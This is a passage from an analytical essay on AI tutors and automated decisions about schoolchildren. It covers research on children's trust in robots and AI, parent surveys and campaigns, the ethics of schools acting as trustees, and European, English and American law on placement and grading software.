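The children forgave one mistake but not two. Six- and seven-year-olds were warier than four- and five-year-olds throughout, and also warier than the 168 adults who played the same game. They were also more forgiving of a robot that apologised than of a woman who did. This is a bit worrying because any developer can program an apology.

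Other studies mostly agree that accuracy matters to preschoolers. Stower, Kappas and Sommer found that 111 children aged three to six preferred the informant, robot or human, that had named familiar objects correctly, though they leaned towards the robot when both had. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore and found that the younger ones gave an inaccurate human more benefit of the doubt than an inaccurate robot. These findings are evidence against the idea that small children believe whatever a machine tells them.

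However, in Flanagan and colleagues' study, the experimenter told children every time the partner was wrong. In class, there may be nobody to tell a pupil that an AI tutor has set their level too low, so they have to find the error themselves. According to research reviewed in *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children are more likely to overtrust AI on subjects they don't know. In one of the studies, middle school pupils found a wrong answer from ChatGPT convincing because it was clearly organised. Overtrust is a particularly serious problem for tutoring, because tutors teach pupils things they don't know.

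Children may also defer when they can see the error. *Children can be swayed by robot peer pressure, study says* (Johnson, 2018) describes a version of the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in which children went along with robots that were clearly wrong.

One remedy is to show children AI failing at something they can check. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) describes a game of coloured-grid puzzles for ages six to 12, in which children can see at a glance that the AI's answer is wrong. It's a good idea, but it relies on puzzles that are easy for children and hard for AI, and such puzzles are getting scarcer.

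### Noticing a decision and objecting to it

Before pupils can contest a decision, they must suspect that the software is at fault rather than themselves. But many of the Chinese middle school pupils interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) blamed their own wording when a chatbot gave them wrong answers, and rephrased the question. A pupil who takes the blame for a chatbot's invented reference is unlikely to dispute being placed at a low level in mathematics, because the placement already looks like a judgement of their ability.

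Younger pupils may also have a different idea of when software is at fault. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 American pupils aged eight to 18 build their own chatbots. Some of the younger pupils deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they worked as intended. Older pupils tied trust to openness about limits and uncertainty. The age comparison is exploratory, with 24 pupils aged ten to 13 and 15 aged 14 to 18. But a twelve-year-old who thinks this way might see nothing wrong with a placement rule that puts him in the wrong class, as long as the rule works as designed.

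The closest thing to a test of pupils steering a decision about themselves comes from Belgium. Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, added a slider to a mathematics practice website, so that pupils could raise or lower the program's estimate of their level. The program gave every pupil and every exercise a rating, as chess organisations do for players, and predicted:

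chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((exercise's rating − pupil's rating) ÷ 400))

It then picked two exercises that the pupil had about a 70% chance of getting right. After each answer, it changed the pupil's rating by 160 × (result − predicted chance), where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each pair, pupils with the slider could move their own rating by up to 10%.

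Suppose the program correctly rates Jonas at 1,500 and gives him exercises rated about 1,353, which he has a 70% chance of solving. If he overrates himself and pushes the slider to 1,650, he gets exercises rated about 1,503, and his real chance of success drops to 50%. Two wrong answers would then take about 200 points off his rating, more than the 150 he had added, so his mistake would set him back two exercises. If the program had instead underrated him by 150 points, he could correct it with the slider in seconds.

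Ooge and colleagues randomly gave 76 pupils aged 12 to 17 no slider, the slider alone, or the slider with a chart showing the effects of their changes. The slider alone didn't change how much pupils trusted the program, but those who also saw the chart trusted it more and felt they understood its choices better. Pupils with the slider seemed to set themselves reasonable challenges and to think about how the program worked.

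That is encouraging for teenagers, but each pupil did only six exercises, and the researchers measured trust, not learning. They also didn't make the program wrong on purpose. More trust helps only if the program deserves it, and a chart that reassures pupils could make them less likely to object to a bad estimate. A better test of contesting would set some pupils' levels too low for a lesson and count how many said so. There is very little direct evidence of that kind for school pupils, and a laboratory test still wouldn't reproduce a classroom, where objecting can mean putting up your hand, annoying a teacher and asking for harder work in front of your friends.

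### What parents, teachers and pupils tell pollsters

Recent American surveys cover whether schools should use AI much more often than who should decide a pupil's mark or level. A June 2026 survey by the software company Instructure came closest to covering the second question. Parents and educators found it more acceptable for AI to explain ideas or find resources than to determine final grades or make academic decisions, K-12 Dive reports. This fits the distinction between helping a pupil and judging one, but the sample is weak. Instructure used a volunteer online panel that included 403 parents and 296 schoolteachers and other school staff, and did not weight the results to match the population, according to aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalogue of 360 studies.

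Headline figures on bans depend heavily on who asks and how:

| Survey of American parents, 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, 2,000 parents | Should schools fully block pupils' use of AI? | 56% yes |
| Instructure, 403 parents | Do you favour restricting AI use? | 30% yes |
| National Parents Union, 1,527 parents | Is it important that the school works out how to use AI to support education? | 62% yes |

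(The questions are paraphrased. The first result comes from Terry (2026), in *Parents Across Party Lines Want AI Banned From Classrooms*, and the third from the National Parents Union's *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026).)

It makes little sense for more parents to want AI blocked than restricted, so at least one of these samples or questions is misleading, and none of them is a sound basis for policy on its own.

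Parents agree far more that schools should tell them about AI use. In the National Parents Union survey, 88% said schools should inform parents if their child will use AI, and 84% said schools should "disclose to parents if and how school staff are using AI", with grading among the examples. Disclosure doesn't let parents block the use of AI, but they need to know that software produced a mark to challenge it on those grounds.

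Education Week (2025) reports that nearly seven in ten parents in the 2025 PDK poll opposed giving AI software access to pupils' grades, assessment data or other personal information. Taken literally, their objection would rule out most adaptive tutoring, which needs a record of a pupil's previous problems to choose the next one. Many of those parents were probably thinking of data leaks rather than this use of the data.

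Teachers already use AI in some of these decisions. In an Ipsos survey (2026), 62% of American teachers had used AI for their work, and 40% of those had used it to create learning plans for pupils at different levels. The survey doesn't show how much the teachers changed the plans before using them.

Pupils' own views on who should decide are harder to find. A Common Sense survey found that 68% of teenagers, but only 52% of parents, thought schools had a responsibility to teach pupils to use AI (Education Week (2026)), but this concerns the curriculum rather than marks or levels. Opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. Pupils who tell a pollster they want control may never use the slider, much as pupils in the Tennessee trial seldom messaged a tutor who was one click away.

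### What parents' campaigns ask for

Some parents have begun organising against AI in schools. According to Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three, grew alarmed when her fourth-grader said his class was replacing books with AI-powered reading assessments. Her group joined a coalition that demanded a two-year moratorium on generative AI in New York City's schools. Nationally, more than 250 experts and organisations called in April 2026 for a five-year pause.

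In September, the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade, with limited use in high schools. Los Angeles followed with restrictions for all ages. Parents and teachers in Baltimore have since joined the push for restrictions (Lora, 2026). A petition in Providence, *Pause Generative A.I. in Providence's Pre-K–8 Classrooms*, relays pupils' complaints about AI used in their lessons. It also cites a survey in which students who avoid AI do better academically. That is weak evidence of harm, because struggling students may be more likely to turn to AI.

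The campaigns don't all want the same thing:

- The Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy* would make districts demand independent evidence of safety and effectiveness before pupils use a product.
- Action Network's *Tell State Leaders*, a letter for supporters to send, asks for "real decision-making power" for students, families and educators.
- The California teachers behind an opinion piece in CalMatters (2026) want a pause until teachers have had training and the state has stronger privacy protections.
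- Many parents also want limits on screen time and YouTube, as Klein (2026) reports in *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say*.

Microsoft responded by accepting privacy and safety standards from the American Federation of Teachers, a union. Districts can add these to their contracts. The standards, which Clancy called "a giant nothingburger", ban using pupils' data to train AI models and ban chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment.

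Most of these demands concern whether a product enters the classroom at all. Parents have used that authority effectively, but it is blunt. New York City's restrictions on pupils' use of AI apply specifically to generative AI (New York City Public Schools, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*). An older program that uses knowledge tracing to hold a child on fractions for three weeks isn't generative, so the moratorium doesn't cover it, although the city's new screen-time limits might. Yet such programs usually have more power over a pupil's progress than a chatbot does. Separately, the city's guidance tells teachers not to use AI to determine a pupil's grade (Education Week, 2026).

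### Two inferences that seem to conflict

Children judge their own learning poorly, which is a reason to give the tutor more control. A seven-year-old who stops too early and never asks for help needs someone or something to notice. But children are also badly placed to challenge software that gets them wrong, so there is a case for giving it less control. A child who can't spot a bad decision, or who blames himself for it, can't be relied on to contest it, even where the law gives him the right to.

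Both arguments hold, because they are strongest for different decisions. When a tutor sets another fractions problem or offers an unrequested hint, the child doesn't need to contest anything for the error to come to light. The next few answers will usually expose it. Here the child's weak self-assessment matters more, and the tutor can reasonably take the lead, especially with younger pupils. (The trial of unprompted hints is little guide here, because it tested university students, who are much better than small children at knowing when they're stuck.)

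New answers don't correct a placement in a remedial class or a mark on a report, and a child placed too low may look well placed. A child's silence isn't evidence that the decision was right, so a right to appeal is a poor safeguard for a nine-year-old. An adult has to check for mistakes without waiting for a complaint.

The arguments do conflict when small decisions add up. Each extra fractions problem is trivial, but 80 of them are effectively a placement decision, and a pupil who isn't allowed to skip problems can't get out of it. This is another reason to alert a teacher when a pupil keeps practising without progress.

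Age also changes the balance. The teenagers in Ooge and colleagues' study could adjust their own level sensibly, and a wrong choice would have affected only a couple of exercises. That makes a decent case for giving twelve-year-olds like Jonas a slider to set their level, but not for letting them choose their mathematics class alone, since they would discover a mistake there much later, if at all.

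## Law and ethics of delegating decisions about children

An adult learning Spanish can let an app choose every lesson. If it chooses badly, the adult loses some time and deletes the app. A twelve-year-old can't delegate decisions about his schooling in the same way, because his parents and school have the final say over them. They can't simply hand that authority to anyone who offers to take it.

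### The argument from trusteeship

The ethical argument for limiting what they hand over goes roughly like this:

1. An adult may let software decide things about the adult's own learning, because those decisions belong to the adult, who also bears most of the cost of mistakes.
2. A young child can't give that permission. Children often misjudge what they know and may not realise that a program has misjudged them.
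3. Parents and schools therefore decide for the child. They hold this authority in trust, which means that they must use it for the child's benefit and give it up as the child grows up.
4. A trustee may delegate a task but stays answerable for having delegated it.
5. A school may therefore let software make a decision about a child only if the school can choose the software carefully, limit what it does, check the results and correct mistakes in time.

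The idea of holding a child's rights in trust comes from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) quotes his description of them as "autonomy rights in escrow", which adults save for children until they grow up. Adults can violate such a right long before the child could use it. Feinberg's example is cutting off a baby's legs, which violates the child's right to walk later. In a milder case, a school that never teaches Jonas algebra has closed off engineering to him, even if nobody forbids it.

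No school can keep every option open, since an hour spent on fractions can't be spent on music. Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future is more useful as a reason to take extra care with decisions that close off many options and are hard to reverse. In *No right to an open future*, Millum denies that children have this distinct right, and argues that the valid claims made in its name rest on children's interests or on other, less controversial rights. This objection hardly affects the argument here, which needs only the premise that adults must decide for the child's benefit.

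The comparison with a legal trust is flawed because, as Pike (2020) points out in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, it's unclear who sets up a moral trust, who selects the trustees and who the beneficiaries are. This objection is stronger against calling parents trustees than against calling schools trustees, because the state gives schools their powers and pupils are plainly among the people schools exist to benefit.

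In *What is a child?*, Schapiro (1999) asks what could justify treating someone "as if her life is not quite her own to lead". The answer, as summarised in PLATO's *What is a child*, is that children haven't yet formed a stable perspective of their own from which to exercise authority over themselves. They develop one partly through play, by trying on different selves, and adults have a duty to help them "work their way out of childhood".

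On this account, an AI tutor or a very strict teacher that made every choice for Jonas could teach him fractions well and still let him down, because he would get no practice at choosing. PLATO's summary also raises doubts about whether Schapiro's definition fits ordinary judgements about who is a child. It probably doesn't, since many 40-year-olds lack a settled perspective on their lives, yet few people think a school should pick their courses.

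### What a trustee can delegate

The law on money held in trust shows what staying answerable for delegated decisions could involve. Under England's Trustee Act 2000, trustees can hire someone to manage the trust's investments, but they must choose that person with care, set out a written policy and keep the arrangement under review. If they do, they usually aren't liable for the manager's own mistakes.

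A head teacher should be able to explain why the school chose an AI tutor, what the tutor may decide and how the school would find out if it were going wrong, but isn't to blame for every bad hint it gives. Nevada's schools couldn't have explained their at-risk scores in this way, because the company that produced the scores kept its algorithm secret.

Under the same Act, trustees of an ordinary private trust can pay someone to manage its investments but must decide for themselves who receives its assets. Choosing Jonas's next problem is more like managing the investments, while choosing which pupils get into a class is more like deciding who receives the assets. I wouldn't base a policy on this analogy, but it suggests that what a decision is about matters as well as how big it is.

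Unlike a human agent such as a fund manager, software can't be sued for carelessness, so responsibility for its errors has to fall on the school or the supplier. If the supplier's contract disclaims that responsibility, the school keeps all of it, whether or not the staff realise.

### Replies to the argument

Teachers' judgement can be biased too, as Florida's referrals for gifted classes showed, but the trusteeship argument doesn't depend on teachers judging well. A teacher who is bad at spotting talent ought to look at the software's list, just as a trustee who is bad at choosing investments ought to take advice.

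The reply does expose a weakness in how schools apply the argument, because a teacher whose placements nobody checks is answerable only in theory. A school that audits its software but never its staff favours human error only because it is used to it.

A school can also wrong children by refusing to use a better tool, just as a trustee can fail a beneficiary by leaving money uninvested. Suppose a school has to place 100 pupils, and its teachers would misplace 25 while the software would misplace 15. If the school leaves the decision to teachers, ten more pupils end up in the wrong class. They are harmed even if nobody can identify them.

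Requiring teachers to approve each placement won't necessarily help. If they corrected four of the software's 15 mistakes but reversed nine of its correct decisions, 20 pupils would be in the wrong class, five more than without the approval step. In that case, the school would do better to stay answerable through audits and appeals.

I think this reply refutes any blanket rule that a human must decide. But it holds only if the tool is better for the pupils concerned, and the New York placement trial showed that accurate predictions don't establish that.

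Adolescents should gain a say as they mature. According to LaFollette's *Circumscribed Autonomy*, the standard view is that officials decide what is best for children and treat a child's opinion as "one additional bit of information". That seems reasonable for a six-year-old but rather insulting to a sixteen-year-old. It also prepares children badly for adulthood, because someone who makes no decisions before eighteen becomes an adult with no experience of making them.

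It is hard to justify adulthood as the point at which people should be free to make their own poor choices. The usual explanation is that children lack certain capacities. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, asks why an adult's poor choice deserves more respect than a child's if both lead to the same harm. Trials of AI help make this question harder to answer, because university students also misjudged which kind of feedback taught them more. If poor judgement justifies hiding the solution from a fifteen-year-old, it seems to justify hiding it from a nineteen-year-old too.

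On one view, authority over a child depends on relationships as well as capacities. Parents and teachers have responsibilities to a particular child that strangers don't have. A software company could therefore overrule a teenager only on behalf of a school or parent, within limits they have set.

### The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, most countries have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which dates from 1989, although the United States has not. Three of its articles come close to the trusteeship argument:

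- Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. It says "a" primary consideration, so a school may also weigh costs and other pupils' interests.
- Article 5 protects the role of parents in guiding a child, in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities".
- Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them. Adults must give those views due weight, according to the child's age and maturity.

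Under Article 12, the school should ask Jonas before it moves him, although he has no veto over his mathematics class. A program that reassigns pupils overnight does so without asking them.

The UN committee that monitors the Convention applied it to digital technology in General Comment 25 (2021), which isn't binding but carries weight as an interpretation. The committee warned that automated decisions based on biased or partial data can discriminate against children. It also called on states to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions, or to limit their opportunities. Taken literally, the part about behaviour would rule out AI tutors, which have to influence pupils' behaviour to be useful. The part about limiting opportunities is easier to apply, and it fits decisions about pupils' placement well.

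### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

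Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that such a measure "should not concern a child". A recital can't create a ban by itself, but European regulators have interpreted this one to mean that organisations shouldn't normally rely on the exceptions to justify such measures for children, though they may sometimes need to, for example to protect a child's welfare.

Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, so a school might try to avoid it by having somebody click "approve". Under the regulators' guidance, this isn't enough, because the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company producing a credit score can itself be making an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a supplier whose risk score effectively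 decides who goes into Jonas's remedial class, though the case concerned loans.

The other weak point is the requirement of a significant effect. Losing a place on a course probably meets it, but being given one extra fractions problem certainly doesn't.

Parental consent is an unreliable way around these limits. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå for using facial recognition to take attendance in a small trial, even though the families had agreed. The authority held that the consent wasn't valid because pupils depend on their school and can't refuse freely. Parental consent to automated placement could be invalid for the same reason.

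Other parts of the GDPR can apply where Article 22 might not. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate, like England's exam boards, calculated grades partly from schools' past results. Norway's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to order corrections, arguing that the grades were unfair and inaccurate personal data. That argument applies whether or not a human took part in the calculation.

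Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. It permits the uses it classes as high-risk, but suppliers have to test and document those systems and schools have to supervise them. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the high-risk uses in education:

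- deciding who gets into a school or programme
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer the learning process
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "steering the learning process" much more narrowly than the phrase suggests, since it seems to describe every adaptive tutor. Under the draft, an evaluation counts only if it feeds into a grade, a qualification or another formal judgement. The draft explicitly excludes tutoring systems that give feedback and programs that adjust the difficulty of the work, on the grounds that they support learning and generally don't make final decisions about a pupil's path.

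Applied to Jonas's week, the draft would give roughly these results:

| What the software does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Chooses another fractions problem | No |
| Gives a hint he didn't request | No |
| Marks homework that is only for practice | No |
| Marks homework that counts towards his final grade | Yes |
| Sets his starting level within the program | Unclear |
| Recommends him for a remedial class | Yes |

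The draft is unclear about the starting level because it excludes programs that adjust difficulty but includes those that determine the "course, programme, or training module" a pupil should follow next. Moving Jonas from fractions to ratios could fall into either category depending on how the supplier has organised its menu, which shouldn't determine how the law applies.

A practice tool can also become high-risk if teachers start using it differently. In the draft's example, teachers use a learning assistant's end-of-unit reports to decide grades. Few teachers who copy practice scores into a gradebook will know that, under the Act, a school that repurposes an ordinary tool for a high-risk use can take on the supplier's legal duties as well as its own.

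The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the draft, human involvement has no effect on a tool's classification, so a placement tool is still high-risk when a teacher signs off on its decisions. That seems right to me, because the teacher may approve nearly everything the tool recommends.

Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classed as high-risk. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, and override or stop it. The school must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties don't specify how much time overseers need, so a supervisor with 11 seconds to check each message, as in the LearnLM team's simulation, might formally satisfy them.

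Public institutions must assess how a high-risk system is likely to affect fundamental rights before using it. A pupil can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

#### When the duties start

Schools don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The first standard came out only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and the rest are still in development.

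The duties won't cover systems already on the market before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private school could in principle keep using an unchanged placement program indefinitely. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to sell as much as they can before December 2027.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A tutor therefore can't use a webcam to infer that Jonas is frustrated and make his work easier, but it can make his work easier after he gets five questions wrong.

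### England's standards for generative AI

The product safety standards from England's Department for Education, *Generative AI* (2026), focus more on the help pupils get. They are guidance for suppliers, but schools can also use them when choosing products. Under the standards, learner-facing products should start with hints, ask pupils to try a step or explain their thinking, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Pupils should face some friction, or need a teacher's approval, before they can switch from coaching to a mode that gives solutions more readily.

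The trials of AI assistance provide decent support for requiring learners to make an attempt before getting help. They didn't test whether a teacher should have to approve a change of mode.

The standards also set hard limits on session length, which a teacher can override only by recording a reason. Unfortunately, the requirement to record a reason applies only to time limits. If teachers who overrode Cognitive Tutor's mastery rule had recorded their reasons, researchers would have known much more about which overrides were sensible.

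Products should also avoid names and conversational habits that suggest they are people, and shouldn't deceive users. LearnLM's instructions to pose as a human tutor would break both rules.

Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, reports that many of the latest updates reflect a consultation with students. This is a good example of applying Article 12 to policy, which may be more realistic than expecting a nine-year-old to challenge an algorithm's decisions.

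The standards contain much less about marks and levels. Suppliers should have a formal complaints process for safety problems with the software, but nothing in it clearly helps a pupil who thinks a program has put them in the wrong group.

### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 or the AI Act, but its special education rules are stricter than either in one respect. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a school can't use any single measure or assessment as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or which programme is appropriate. The school also needs parents' consent before the first evaluation, and parents are part of the group that decides the placement.

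The rule is a sensible response to measurement error, but a school could defeat its purpose by counting three scores from the same program as three measures. The rule also doesn't protect Jonas, who has no disability and is only on a list for remedial mathematics.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect their child's school records and ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading ones. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing. Parents can use this procedure to show that the school recorded a mark wrongly, but not to argue that the work deserved a better one. These rights pass to the student at 18. Under the GDPR, the rights over a child's data belong to the child from the start, although a parent often has to exercise them.

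#### Larry P. v. Riles

The best-known American case about tests and placement began in San Francisco in 1971, when Black families sued over the use of IQ tests to place their children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", the official term at the time. In 1968–69, Black children made up about 9% of California's pupils but 27% of the pupils in these classes.

In 1979, the federal judge Robert Peckham ruled for the families. He found that the IQ tests were culturally biased, that California hadn't shown they were valid for placing Black children, and that the classes were dead ends that taught little of the normal curriculum. He barred the state from using IQ tests to place Black children in such classes without the court's approval. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 1984.

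Schools were supposed to consider other evidence too, but Peckham found that the IQ score dominated in practice. In *PASE v. Hannon* (1980), John Grady, a federal judge in Chicago, reached the opposite conclusion about much the same tests. Grady read through the questions, found only nine of them suspect, and accepted that the other evidence used in placement was a sufficient safeguard. The judges disagreed about whether the tests were biased and how much the score influenced placement, and a court considering placement software would face both questions.

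The later history of the ban supports the reply that refusing a tool can wrong a child. In 1986, Peckham extended the ban on IQ tests for Black children to all special education. Some Black parents who suspected their children had learning disabilities then sued to get them the tests. Peckham lifted the extension in 1992.

A similar lawsuit would be harder to win today. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue under the federal rules against unintentional racial disparities in publicly funded programmes. Families would have to prove intentional discrimination or rely on another law, such as the one on special education.

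#### State laws on AI

Recent state laws mostly regulate who teaches, or tell schools to write policies:

- Illinois passed a law in 2025, in force since January 2026, that stops community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a human teacher.
- Another Illinois law of 2025 required the state education board to write guidance on AI for schools.
- Ohio gave school districts until July 2026 to adopt a policy on AI.
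- Nevada barred public schools in 2025 from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

None of these four laws gives pupils a right to have a human review a mark or a level. Nevada's is particularly odd because it bars schools from letting AI counsel a troubled pupil, while the state's funding formula lets a secret model determine whether the school gets extra money for that pupil.

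### What these rules leave out

Most of these laws apply to a single, identifiable decision with serious consequences, but much of a tutor's power over a pupil consists of decisions too small to qualify.

Suppose Jonas's program gives him six minutes of unnecessary practice a day. Over 180 school days, that comes to 18 hours, which is an eighth of the year's lessons if he has four hours of mathematics a week for 36 weeks. He could finish the year well behind a classmate who started at the same level, even though no one made a significant decision about him on any one day. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and under the Commission's draft the program isn't high-risk.

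The new rules apply less to older, simpler software. England's standards cover only generative AI. The AI Act doesn't cover programs that carry out rules written only by people, so it probably doesn't cover a program that requires three correct answers in a row. Whether it covers knowledge tracing may depend on how the developer obtained the parameters. Yet the two methods can give exactly the same result for a pupil who makes no mistakes.

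A pupil whom nobody considered also has few remedies. Explanations and appeals help people who know about a decision and object to it, but a child whom the software never suggests for advanced mathematics has no decision to appeal. American special education is again an exception, because schools must look for children with disabilities without waiting for parents to ask.

The law on suspending disabled pupils also offers a precedent for adding up small decisions. Normally, a school can suspend a disabled pupil for a few days without legally changing the pupil's placement. But if a series of short suspensions forms a pattern and adds up to more than ten school days in a year, the law treats it as a change of placement, and extra protections apply. A similar rule for tutoring software could count how many weeks behind the class a program has let a pupil fall, and require the school to treat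 the total as a placement decision once it passed a limit.
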